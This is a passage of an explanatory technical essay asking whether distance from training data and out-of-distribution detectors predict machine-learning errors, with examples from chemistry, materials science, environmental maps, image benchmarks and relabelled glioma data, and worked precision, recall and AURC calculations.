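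Sometimes error is unrelated to distance from the training data. Slides from VCCLAB (2006), a virtual chemistry laboratory, describe a formula that uses only two properties of each molecule to predict how toxic 384 aromatic compounds are to a single-celled pond organism. Its error did not vary with distance. A plausible explanation is that the formula captures how these compounds cause harm, and so would work as well for unusual compounds as for common ones.

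A larger average error doesn't necessarily make a prediction useless either. Variational AI's *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks* reports how well several algorithms predicted how strongly compounds block 37 kinases, a family of proteins. Every algorithm's error rose with distance from the training set. Typical predictions were off by a factor of about 3 near the training data, and by factors of 10 or even 26 farther away. The company, which develops its own prediction software, points out that a model with a 26-fold error can still distinguish a strong drug candidate from an inactive compound. The vast majority of drug-like molecules are at a Tanimoto distance of more than 0.6 from any compound already tested on common kinases, so a rule that accepts only molecules within 0.4 or 0.6 would reject most of the molecules a chemist might want to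 explore.

### Maps

Environmental scientists train models on measurements from a limited number of places and then predict values for a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma define a model's *area of applicability* as the region where its average error should match its *cross-validation* error. Cross-validation divides the training data into parts, or folds, and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others.

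They calculate the dissimilarity index described earlier for each training point, using the nearest training point in a different fold, and set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these values. They chose this percentile by simulating 972 prediction tasks on a map of Europe, in which climate variables determined the true value at every location. With this cut-off, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average, while the error outside was considerably higher.

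In one of these tasks, a random forest trained on 50 locations predicted a value between 0 and 1. Its root mean squared error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The dissimilarity index correlated with the absolute error at each location (correlation 0.71), but disagreement among the forest's trees had a different spatial pattern from the errors. *Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* (2019) reports a similar result in chemistry, where disagreement among several models did not identify large errors in predicted melting points.

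A correlation of 0.71 with individual errors is unusually strong. This is partly because the climate variables in the simulation fully determined the true values, so missing coverage accounted for much of the error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship when the available variables are poor predictors. They also caution that a large dissimilarity means the model's performance is unknown, not that its error is necessarily large.

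The boundary of the area of applicability also depends on how researchers estimate the error. When Meyer and Pebesma used 500 training points in 50 clusters, ordinary cross-validation gave an estimated error of 0.021, because nearly every test point had a close neighbour in the training folds. Leaving out whole clusters raised the estimate to 0.039 and made the area considerably larger. The true error was 0.024 inside the smaller area and 0.043 inside the larger one, so both estimates were roughly right for their areas. The cut-off has since changed. *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for assessing such maps, gives it as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

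### Density around atoms

Zeni and colleagues found that hull membership did not predict the accuracy of their models of atomic forces, then tested whether the density of nearby training points was a better predictor.

1. They estimated the data's *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which the points spread out locally. For this they used the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours, since the distribution of these ratios depends only on the dimension.
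2. For each test point they took in more and more neighbours until the density around the next neighbour differed too much from the density around the test point itself. This gave a number of neighbours k, larger in evenly filled regions than in uneven ones.
3. They divided k − 1 by the number of training points times the volume of the ball that reaches the k-th neighbour.

For example, with 1,000 training points, an intrinsic dimension of 2, and 11 neighbours within a radius of 0.5, the volume is about 0.785 and the density is 10 / (1,000 × 0.785), or about 0.013. If the 11 neighbours were ten times farther away, the density would be 100 times lower in two dimensions, but ten billion times lower in ten dimensions. Zeni and colleagues therefore used the logarithm of the density.

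They then trained linear models on the six-element dataset and on the gold clusters. Each gold model was trained on data from one temperature and predicted forces at the other four. They grouped the test atoms by density and averaged the error within each group. In all the datasets, the average error rose as density fell. The relationship differed between materials and models, so a given density doesn't correspond to a fixed error.

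Individual errors varied widely around the average. Within a typical group, their standard deviation was about half the mean, so two atoms with the same density could have quite different errors. The logarithm of the distance to the nearest training point, which is simpler to calculate, predicted error about as well as this density estimate did. So did the disagreement among five models trained on different samples of the data. A standard density estimate that ignored the intrinsic dimension correlated only weakly with error.

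### Single errors and averaged errors

In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the same score to predict single errors and averaged ones, so the two can be compared directly. They estimate density by placing a small bump of fixed width on each training point and adding the bumps together. The score runs from 0, where the training data are densest, to 1, where no bump reaches.

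The study tested four kinds of model on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset. Some test sets were random, and others were whole clusters of similar data left out of training. A single prediction counted as good if its error was below the training data's average deviation from the mean. The study also sorted predictions by score into ten bins and judged each bin by its average error. The measure of success was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the share of good cases for a score with no information.

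For single predictions, the area ranged from 0.61 to 0.98 across the 20 combinations of dataset and model. It always exceeded the value for an uninformative score, but sometimes only slightly. For one model of superconductors, it was 0.70 against 0.62. For bins, the area was 1.00 in 16 of the 20 combinations. Bins look much more predictable because averaging removes most of the variation between individual errors, and because there are only ten bins to separate. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a cut-off on so few bins can overfit.

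They chose the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall. For single predictions, this cut-off accepted essentially everything in 7 of the 20 combinations, so it didn't help decide which predictions to reject. The method also works better for large failures than for small ones. On the artificial dataset, when they lowered the error limit to a hundredth of its usual value, only 19% of the predictions the method accepted were within the limit.

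The same score was often better at recognising unfamiliar chemistry. It separated steels from unrelated materials with an area of 0.99, but for detecting individual errors in predicted steel strength the area was only 0.62 to 0.83. These are different tasks with different shares of positive cases, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a score can be very good at identifying unfamiliar materials and still mediocre at finding wrong predictions. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) nevertheless applies the method to models of 33 materials properties and labels each new prediction as inside or outside the domain.

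### Leaving out whole elements

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested whether models fail where a chemist might expect them to, such as on compounds of an element missing from the training data. They used more than 700 tasks drawn from three large databases. For each task, they trained a model only on materials without a certain feature, such as a particular element, a row of the periodic table or a type of crystal symmetry, and tested it on the materials with that feature. The models mainly predicted *formation energy*, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

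The models did well on most tasks. In one database, a neural network called ALIGNN, which treats a crystal as a network of connected atoms, had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements. A simpler model built from decision trees exceeded 0.95 for 68%. When the researchers left out a space group, which is a type of crystal symmetry, ALIGNN exceeded 0.95 every time. All of these test sets came from a different distribution than the training data, so a different distribution alone was a poor predictor of failure. The worst results were for a few nonmetals, mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

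To explain the difference, Li and colleagues examined where the test compounds lay in the model's learned representation. They used UMAP to plot the representation in two dimensions, then estimated the density of training compounds around each test compound on the plot. When they left out magnesium, 76% of the test compounds fell in well-covered regions, and R² was much lower for the other 24%. When they left out oxygen, 87% fell outside the well-covered regions and had an R² near zero, while some of those inside had an R² above 0.9.

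Average error tended to fall as the density of training data rose, and large errors were more common in thinly covered regions. Density therefore separated accurate groups of compounds from inaccurate ones, but it correlated imperfectly with the errors for individual compounds.

The two-dimensional plot is a weak point in the method. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together, but it can stretch or compress the distances between points, so density on the plot may not match density in the original representation. The result also depends on the settings, which here included a neighbourhood of 50 points and a density cut-off of 0.001. Zeni and colleagues had already found that a two-dimensional view of atomic data can make every test point appear covered. The large gap in R² suggests that the plots preserve something relevant to accuracy, but they can't show how many oxygen compounds are far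 from the training data in the original representation.

Predictions can also be useful when R² is near zero. In one database, ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds had a correlation of 0.9 with the true energies, and R² was low because the model consistently overestimated them. A chemist could still use the model to rank these compounds, or correct most of the error with a simple adjustment, but couldn't tell from distance alone that the errors share a direction.

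Error can also rise as distance to the training data falls. When Li and colleagues enlarged a training set of compounds without hydrogen from 10,000 to a million, ALIGNN's error on compounds with hydrogen rose about fivefold. In any fixed representation, adding data tends to bring the nearest training example closer, so anyone judging by that distance alone would have expected the error to fall.

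### Removing the most relevant data

In *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, Xiao and Tadano (2026) measured separation in the full representation instead of the two-dimensional projection. They found that compounds containing more of an element left out of training were generally farther from the training compounds, and models were generally less accurate on them. If magnesium is left out, for example, a compound that is only one-tenth magnesium can still resemble many compounds without it.

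They then tested whether accuracy depends on having the right kind of data nearby. They took a network already trained to predict atomic forces and energies and used its inner layers to represent each compound as a point in a space. Increasing the proportion of an element in a compound moves the compound's point in a roughly constant direction. They counted two elements as similar if their directions were close. For copper, the six most similar elements were silver, gold, nickel, mercury, cadmium and palladium.

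For each of about 60 left-out elements, Xiao and Tadano removed all training compounds containing any of the six elements most similar to it. For comparison, they instead removed the compounds containing any of the elements ranked 11th to 16th in similarity. They always trained on 10,000 compounds, and they tested on compounds in which the left-out element made up more than 40% of the atoms.

In the largest database, removing the six most similar elements raised the error in formation energy by 100 to 110 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. Removing the lower-ranked elements changed it by less than 5 meV per atom. For comparison, Li's models had total errors of 20 to 70 meV per atom on a random test set from the same database. For the band gap, removing the top six elements changed the error by 42 to 85 meV, and removing the lower-ranked ones changed it by less than 2 meV.

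This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Xiao and Tadano changed the training data while keeping its size and the test compounds fixed. It shows that a model's predictions for a new element depend heavily on data from a few related elements. But similarity only moderately predicts which elements will have high error. For each left-out element, they averaged the six highest similarities. Higher averages went with lower model error, with rank correlations from −0.29 to −0.74.

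### Why the representation decides the result

The choice of representation changed which elements appeared hard. When Xiao and Tadano compared elements by listed properties such as electronegativity and atomic radius, oxygen and fluorine had relatively high similarity scores, although models did badly on both. Their scores were lower with the network's learned representation, which matched the errors better.

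This choice matters so much because the upper limit on error depends on L_y, the rate at which the true answer changes with distance, and L_y depends on the representation. If two molecules have the same fingerprint but different toxicity, the distance between them is zero and no value of L_y can account for the difference, so being close to the training data no longer guarantees a small error. *Review of the state of science*, a review of toxicity models for pesticides, warns that fingerprints can miss subtle differences between very similar structures.

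Irrelevant features cause the opposite problem. If the hospital added each patient's telephone number to the two blood measurements, nearly every new patient would be far from the training data, but their diagnoses would be no harder to predict from the blood measurements. Meyer and Pebesma reduce this problem by weighting the variables. Without the weighting, the correlation between dissimilarity and error in their example fell from 0.71 to 0.62. Schultz and colleagues found that their method separated good predictions from bad ones somewhat better with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000, and they recommend selecting relevant features first.

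Photographs are an extreme case. Variational AI found no correlation between an ImageNet photograph's pixel distance from the nearest training photograph and the probability that a standard network assigned to the correct class. Two pictures of the same class were no closer in pixel distance than two pictures of different classes. A Persian cat's nearest match might be an electric fan with a similar pattern of light and dark. Distance in another representation of the photographs could still help to predict error.

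The way inputs are represented can also determine whether a model succeeds. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested describe an element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so an element left out of training can still lie between familiar ones. A language model that read crystal descriptions as text was among the better models on random test sets but the worst on most of the left-out elements. Li and colleagues suggest that it may treat element names as unrelated symbols, which would leave it no way to relate a new element to similar ones in the training data.

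## Would a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catch a model's errors?

Distance from the training data often predicted individual errors poorly, and a bad representation or a crude score could explain part of that. But even a detector that perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs would still miss every error on a familiar input and flag every unfamiliar input that the model gets right.

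### Precision and recall of a perfect detector

Every input falls into one of four groups, with A, B, C and D standing for the number of inputs in each.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (not flagged) | A | B |
| Unfamiliar (flagged) | C | D |

If we use the flag to forecast errors, then

precision = D / (C + D) and recall = D / (B + D).

When a perfect detector flags unfamiliar inputs as likely errors, its precision is the model's error rate on those inputs, and its recall is the share of all the model's errors that fall on them. With detection already perfect, only a different model or a different mix of inputs can improve either number.

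Suppose a model gets 94% of 9,000 familiar inputs right. It also receives 1,000 unfamiliar ones. In one case these are shifted inputs, such as brighter photographs, and the model gets 80% right. In the other they all belong to new classes, so it gets none right.

| | Shifted inputs | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar inputs | 540 | 540 |
| Errors on unfamiliar inputs | 200 | 1,000 |
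| Right answers flagged | 800 | 0 |
| Precision | 20% | 100% |
| Recall | 27% | 65% |
| AUROC for failure prediction | 0.59 | 0.82 |

The perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 for recognising unfamiliar inputs in both columns. Its AUROC for predicting the model's errors is much lower, counting a tie between two inputs as half a correct ranking.

With shifted inputs, the flag does help predict errors, since the model is more than three times as likely to be wrong on a flagged input as on an unflagged one. But discarding all the flagged inputs lowers the error rate only from 7.4% to 6% and throws away 800 right answers. When the flagged inputs come from new classes, discarding them lowers the error rate from 15.4% to 6% and loses no right answers.

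### Simulating a perfect detector

Guérin and colleagues could test a perfect detector without building one because they knew which dataset each image came from. They could flag every image from the unfamiliar dataset and compare those flags with the network's errors.

They used three standard collections of small images: CIFAR-10, its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new classes, such as house numbers shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Three contained the original test images with changed brightness, added blur or coarser pixels, and three contained adversarial images. They tested two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 tests.

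For new classes, precision was always 100%, because a network can't correctly classify an image from a class it wasn't trained on. Median recall was below 93%, so in most of these tests the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Recall was lower for the altered and adversarial images. Precision was also lower, because the networks still classified many of those images correctly.

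The recall figures depend on how many unfamiliar images the researchers include. If the familiar and new-class sets are equally large and the network misclassifies 7.5% of familiar images, recall is 1/1.075, or 93%. If new classes make up a tenth of the inputs, recall falls to about 60%. The experiment therefore probably overstates the share of errors that a perfect detector would catch in a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs.

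Guérin and colleagues conclude that very good detection results can give a false impression of safety. They also compared six real detectors, which ranked differently on recognising unfamiliar images than on catching errors.

### Where does "unfamiliar" begin?

A perfect detector needs a correct answer about which inputs are unfamiliar, and Guérin and colleagues argue that none exists for shifted images. When they brightened photographs in steps, the network's accuracy fell at every step, from 93.7% to 37.9%, with no clear point at which a photograph became out-of-distribution. At a brightness factor of 2, the network was still right four times out of five. At a factor of 4, they ask whether one of the photographs still shows a dog, so even the correct label is in doubt.

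The choice of cut-off matters a lot. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 photographs at each of the four brightness levels, and three engineers each build a detector that is perfect by their own definition of an unfamiliar input.

| Photographs that count as unfamiliar | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 2 and above | 42% | 95% |
| Factor 3 and above | 53% | 80% |
| Factor 4 only | 62% | 47% |

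Under one clear definition that Guérin and colleagues mention, a set of images is out-of-distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. But this definition applies to sets, not to single images, and we can't use it to forecast accuracy because we need to know the accuracy already to apply it.

### A better model makes the flag less precise

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, tested several networks on the same shifted images, including those in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions of objects from ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that its creators chose because a classifier had confidently got them wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag every image in each set, so its precision in catching a network's errors would be 100% minus that network's accuracy on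 the set.

| Network | Precision on ImageNet-R | Precision on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on ImageNet | 64% | 100% |
| CLIP with a ResNet50 | 39% | 77% |
| CLIP with a ViT-B/16 | 22% | 50% |
| CLIP with a ViT-L/14 | 12% | 29% |

CLIP is a family of models that learned from a much wider range of captioned images. A painting of a dog may be familiar to these models, so the table partly reflects a mismatch between the ImageNet-based flag and their training data. But the same mismatch can arise in practice when an engineer replaces a model and keeps the old definition of "unfamiliar". With the strongest CLIP model, seven out of eight flags on ImageNet-R would be false alarms.

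Researchers have disagreed about whether a detector should reject all shifted images or accept them all. Averly and Chao point out that rejecting them all means assuming the model always fails on such images, while accepting them all means assuming it never does. They propose rejecting any input the deployed model gets wrong, which is the same idea as model scope.

Real detectors are sometimes nearly perfect, and the formulas then hold for them too. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their detector measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges, without using the network. It flags an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.

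This detector flagged 99.8% of the test images as unfamiliar at the mildest level of added random noise, and all of them at the two stronger levels. The network was wrong on 32%, 60% and 82% of the images at the three levels, so the flag's precision as a predictor of errors was also 32%, 60% and 82%.

Dario and colleagues defend the rejections at the mildest noise level as a precaution. They argue that such noise is rare in practice, so a high rejection rate for abnormal images is acceptable. That seems reasonable for an occasional bad image, but less so if a faulty camera adds mild noise to every image of a landing. They also have one monitor that checks the aircraft's position and another that examines the network's inner layers, but they judge that their monitors still reject too many good predictions for safety-critical use.

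### Errors on familiar inputs

Without added noise, the runway network was wrong on about 20% of test images. The detector flagged 19% of the images and caught only a fifth of the errors, about as many as random flagging would catch. Among the images it accepted, the error rate was still 20%.

Models can be wrong even about their own training data. One of Guérin's networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, the most familiar inputs possible. A detector that treats the whole training set as safe will accept the same mistakes. Guérin and colleagues therefore removed misclassified training images before fitting a simple detector, which draws boxes around the training data in the network's inner representation. This raised average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no change in precision. The gain was small but consistent across their tests.

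**Ambiguity** causes some of these errors. If 30% of the patients with a certain pair of blood measurements have the disease, the best any model can do is to predict "healthy" and be wrong about the other 30%. In general, the lowest possible error rate at an input x is

1 − (the probability of the most likely label at x).

Recording more patients with those measurements makes the input more familiar but leaves this limit where it was.

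Photographs can be just as ambiguous. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which describes a new effort to correct ImageNet's validation labels, discusses a photograph of one of two snake species that look nearly identical to non-experts. The annotators confirmed the species only by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) lists pairs of ImageNet classes that are hard to separate, such as "screen" and "monitor", and two classes both called "maillot".

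An ambiguous input makes a good model uncertain, so a detector that relies on the model's uncertainty may flag it even if it is familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, count this as a fault because such detectors conflate being uncertain with being out-of-distribution. But flagging ambiguous inputs helps catch errors. A detector can therefore get worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs while getting better at predicting errors, so an imperfect detector can predict errors better than a perfect one.

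**Wrong labels** also produce apparent errors, since a model that gives the true answer then counts as wrong. Wrong labels are common among images selected for difficulty. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of 10,980 such images, about half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of these images have a wrong label, depending on the method. Earlier annotators had rejected every proposed label for 39% of the photographs that could be traced to ImageNet's validation set, compared with 6% for the validation set as a whole.

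Wrong labels can distort our estimate of how many errors a detector misses. If 180 of the 540 errors on familiar inputs in the first example are really labelling mistakes, correcting them raises the share of errors caught by a perfect detector of shifted inputs from 27% to 36%, although neither the model nor the detector has changed.

**Rare subgroups** are harder to classify as familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose 100 of the 9,000 familiar inputs are patients with an unusual form of a disease, and the model is wrong about half of them. These patients make up about 1% of the familiar inputs but account for 9% of the errors on familiar inputs. A detector that flags inputs from a different distribution should accept these patients, because the training population includes people like them. A density-based detector might flag them, because the training data contains few similar examples. Whether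 a perfect detector catches these errors therefore depends on which definition of extrapolation it uses.

### When the correct answer changes

The definition of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is an example of a labelling rule that changed. Pathologists used to identify glioblastoma mainly by its appearance under a microscope. In 2021 the World Health Organization made genetic features part of the definition. Adult tumours with a mutation in an IDH gene no longer count as glioblastomas, and some tumours that look less aggressive now do, because of other genetic changes.

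*DNA damage response profile distinguishes poor-acting gliomas with shared methylome signatures* (Leelatian, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied the new rules to 792 cases from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. Two neuropathologists reclassified 53% of the lower-grade gliomas and 11% of the glioblastomas. They relabelled 72 lower-grade gliomas as glioblastomas. Many of the other changes occurred because the WHO had abolished a mixed category called oligoastrocytoma.

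A model that had perfectly learned the old diagnoses of all 792 cases would agree with the revised diagnoses in only about 61% of them. Every input would be an exact copy of a training example, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag none of them, and its recall for the model's errors would be zero.

The problem affects datasets that researchers still use. Abbad Andaloussi, Maser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring adult glioma through MRI*, reviewed 28 public collections of brain scans and found only two that follow the 2021 rules. They expect models trained on older collections, including the popular BraTS datasets, to mistake grade 4 astrocytomas for glioblastomas. Relabelling the scans is often impossible because nobody recorded the necessary genetic tests.

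That prediction is about image models, but Zakharova, Efimov and colleagues (2022), in *Reclassification of TCGA Diffuse Glioma Profiles*, measured a similar effect with simpler predictors. They retested genes whose activity had helped distinguish glioblastomas from lower-grade gliomas, using the same archive with updated diagnoses. One gene, FREM2, became a weak marker for almost every comparison. Another, CRNDE, now indicated lower-grade tumours with an IDH mutation.

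A labelling rule can also differ between places. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained a model on census records from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico.

To explain this drop, they estimated how much of it remained when they compared similar people in both places. They attributed 89% of the drop to a difference in how the records relate to income, and the rest to a different mix of people. A detector might well notice that a batch of records came from Puerto Rico, but most of the lost accuracy was on people whose records would have looked ordinary in California.

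In this case the rule had changed partly because the records omitted each person's proficiency in English. When Liu and colleagues added it, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. People whose records had been identical could now have different ones, so part of the change became visible in the inputs.

Such changes seem to be common in tabular data about people and traffic. In 87% of the 169 pairs of places or periods where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a changed relationship accounted for over half of the fall. Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be less common for images, because people usually label an image by looking at it. The glioma scans are an exception, since their labels now depend on genetic tests.

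### The case for detecting new classes

New classes are the best argument for detection, because the model will get every correctly flagged input wrong, however good it becomes. It is also much clearer what counts as a new class than what counts as an unfamiliar level of brightness.

Errors on new classes can also be serious. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fire and smoke detector that must not raise false alarms over fog or steam. If it can only answer "fire" or "smoke", steam is a new class and either answer is wrong. Recall doesn't measure how much harm each error does. If only 10 new-class inputs arrived alongside the 9,000 familiar ones, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch less than 2% of all errors, but those ten might do the most harm.

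In practice, new classes arrive together with shifted inputs. If the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs were half new classes and half shifted inputs that the model classified with 80% accuracy, flagging all of them would give 60% precision and 53% recall. Keeping precision at 100% would require a detector that recognises new classes and ignores changes in lighting or style.

The 540 errors on familiar inputs would remain in any case. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore treat the two tasks as complementary and use two scores, one for whether the input is out-of-distribution and one for whether the model's answer is likely to be right. The system accepts an answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. In their experiments, adding a separate detector to the model's own confidence helped considerably when the new classes looked very different from the training images, but very little when they looked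 similar.

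## Do real detectors forecast errors better than the model's own confidence?

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest one, its confidence, already serves as a forecast of whether its answer is right. A separate detector is worth adding only if it forecasts errors better than confidence does, or catches errors that confidence misses. In the large image benchmarks, no detector consistently beats confidence on familiar images or on shifted images of known classes. Some detectors beat it on new classes, especially classes that look very different from the training images.

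### How the main scores work

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a number, its *logit*. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

The *highest class probability* is the simplest measure of confidence. The *energy score* is the logarithm of the denominator:

energy score = log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, while the energy score also depends on how large the logits are. Here are three possible outputs of a three-class classifier.

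| Logits | Highest class probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4.07 |
| 10, 7, 6 | 0.94 | 10.07 |
| 3.35, 3.35, 0 | 0.49 | 4.06 |

The classifier scores one class far above the others in the first row and two classes about equally in the third, but the energy score is nearly the same in both rows. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a proof that the logarithm of the confidence is a special case of the energy score, in which the largest logit is first subtracted from all the logits. This subtraction removes the information about the logits' overall size.

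The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the network's features, the list of numbers h in its last inner layer. It measures how far h is from the average features μ_c of the nearest class c:

squared distance = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, moving 2 units from the class average along the first gives a squared distance of 1, and moving 2 units along the second gives 16.

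*Nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from h to the closest training examples. Both distances can be unreliable when there are many features. *CORE* (2026) reports that the estimate of Σ can break down, and that a few training examples can become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate share of inputs, which makes unfamiliar inputs seem close to the training data.

*Generative likelihood* comes from a separate model trained to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution. A low likelihood is supposed to mean that the input is unfamiliar.

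| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Highest class probability | How strongly does the classifier favour one class over the rest? |
| Energy score | How much support do the known classes have in total? |
| Mahalanobis distance | How far are the features from the nearest class average, given their usual variation? |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | How far are the features from the closest training examples? |
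| Generative likelihood | How probable is this input under the training distribution? |

Only the first question is directly about whether the answer is right. If the model's probabilities were exact, the chance of an error would be one minus the highest probability, and no other score could rank the answers better. A real model's probabilities are not exact, so the other scores could help.

Generative likelihood is flawed even as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because whether an input came from another source also depends on how probable it is under that source. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar values are centred on 0 and unfamiliar values on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data gives 2 and −2 the same likelihood. But if both sources are equally common, a value of 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar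 as familiar, while a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar.

In this example, detecting unfamiliar values by the perfect model's likelihood gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while ranking the values from low to high gives 0.92. A bad model that placed the centre of the familiar data far to the left would produce that better ranking. Similarly, Li, Lu and colleagues found that a simple generative model of ImageNet features got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as they made it fit the familiar data less well.

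### Averaging the error rate over all thresholds

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks a model's answers, so it can't tell us whether a new method leaves fewer errors overall if the method also changes the model. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend AURC instead, the area under the risk–coverage curve. "Coverage" is the share of answers we accept, and "risk" is the error rate among them. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, gives a form that is easy to calculate by hand. We sort the N answers from safest to riskiest, find the error rate R_k among the first k, and take the average:

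AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

The five answers in the earlier AUROC example, sorted this way, were right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Number of answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer accepted | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Error rate so far | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 |

The average of the bottom row is 0.197. A perfect ranking, with both errors at the end, would give 0.13, and the worst possible ranking would give 0.71.

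Now suppose a better model gets the fifth answer right and the ranking stays the same. Its AURC improves to 0.157 because it makes fewer errors, but its AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.5 because the one remaining error is in the middle of the ranking.

Jaeger and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate how much probability the classifier gives to the true class. The other method averages the classifier's probabilities over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC on both datasets, but the averaging method made the classifier more accurate and had a lower (better) AURC on both.

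AURC values are hard to compare across datasets. With many answers and an overall error rate of e, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of

e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

Papers usually multiply AURC by 1,000, as the rest of this section does. On that scale, the lowest possible value is about 5 when 10% of answers are wrong and about 153 when half are wrong. Any detector will therefore have a high AURC on a test with many new-class images.

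### The founding benchmark

Before Jaeger and colleagues' study, separate groups of researchers worked on finding misclassified inputs, detecting out-of-distribution inputs and estimating uncertainty, and they rarely compared their methods. Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from all these groups on six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. They used small convolutional networks and a *vision transformer*, a newer kind of network, which they had pretrained on ImageNet.

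They also included a wider range of shifts than most earlier work. Some images had noise, blur or other corruptions at five levels of intensity, and some showed new classes. In *sub-class shift*, the network had to name a broad category it knew, but the particular kind of object was new. For example, CIFAR-100's classes fall into 20 groups. The researchers trained the network to name the group, but left one class from each group out of the training data.

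None of the methods beat simple confidence across the full range of shifts. The table gives some of the vision transformer results, as AURC × 1,000.

| Test | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, sub-class shift | 70.0 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Tissue slides, shifted | 62.5 | 95.1 |
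| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 456 | 470 |
| House numbers (SVHN), with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 52.7 | 48.8 |

Mahalanobis distance did much worse than confidence under sub-class shift, probably because an unfamiliar kind of fish can have unusual features and still be easy to recognise as a fish. Distance would then flag many right answers. With new classes, Mahalanobis distance did better than confidence in two of the three tests shown, but by much smaller margins.

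Jaeger and colleagues also removed misclassified familiar images from those new-class tests, so that the results would show how well each score handled the new classes. But errors on familiar images matter in practice. On familiar house numbers alone, Mahalanobis distance had a worse AURC than confidence (5.21 versus 4.02). Its small lead with CIFAR-10 as new classes might therefore shrink or vanish if errors on familiar images counted too.

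Averaging the probabilities over 50 runs often worked slightly better than simple confidence, though the average is still a form of confidence. But it did much worse for the vision transformer on the shifted tissue slides, where it raised AURC from 62.5 to 304.

### A rounding error that handicaps confidence

Some reported advantages of detectors over the model's confidence may come from rounding. Computers usually store the model's confidence as a 32-bit number, which rounds both 0.99999999 and 0.9999999999 to 1. This erases the order of the model's most confident answers.

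Jaeger and colleagues found that this rounding affected 82% of the vision transformer's answers on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of confidence for finding errors from 0.86 to 0.95 and cut its AURC from 3.48 to 0.95. The rounding affected the convolutional networks much less because they were less accurate and less confident. A detector that narrowly beats a vision transformer's 32-bit confidence may therefore do so only because of the rounding. The results in the table above use 64-bit numbers.

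### Recognising new classes without recognising errors

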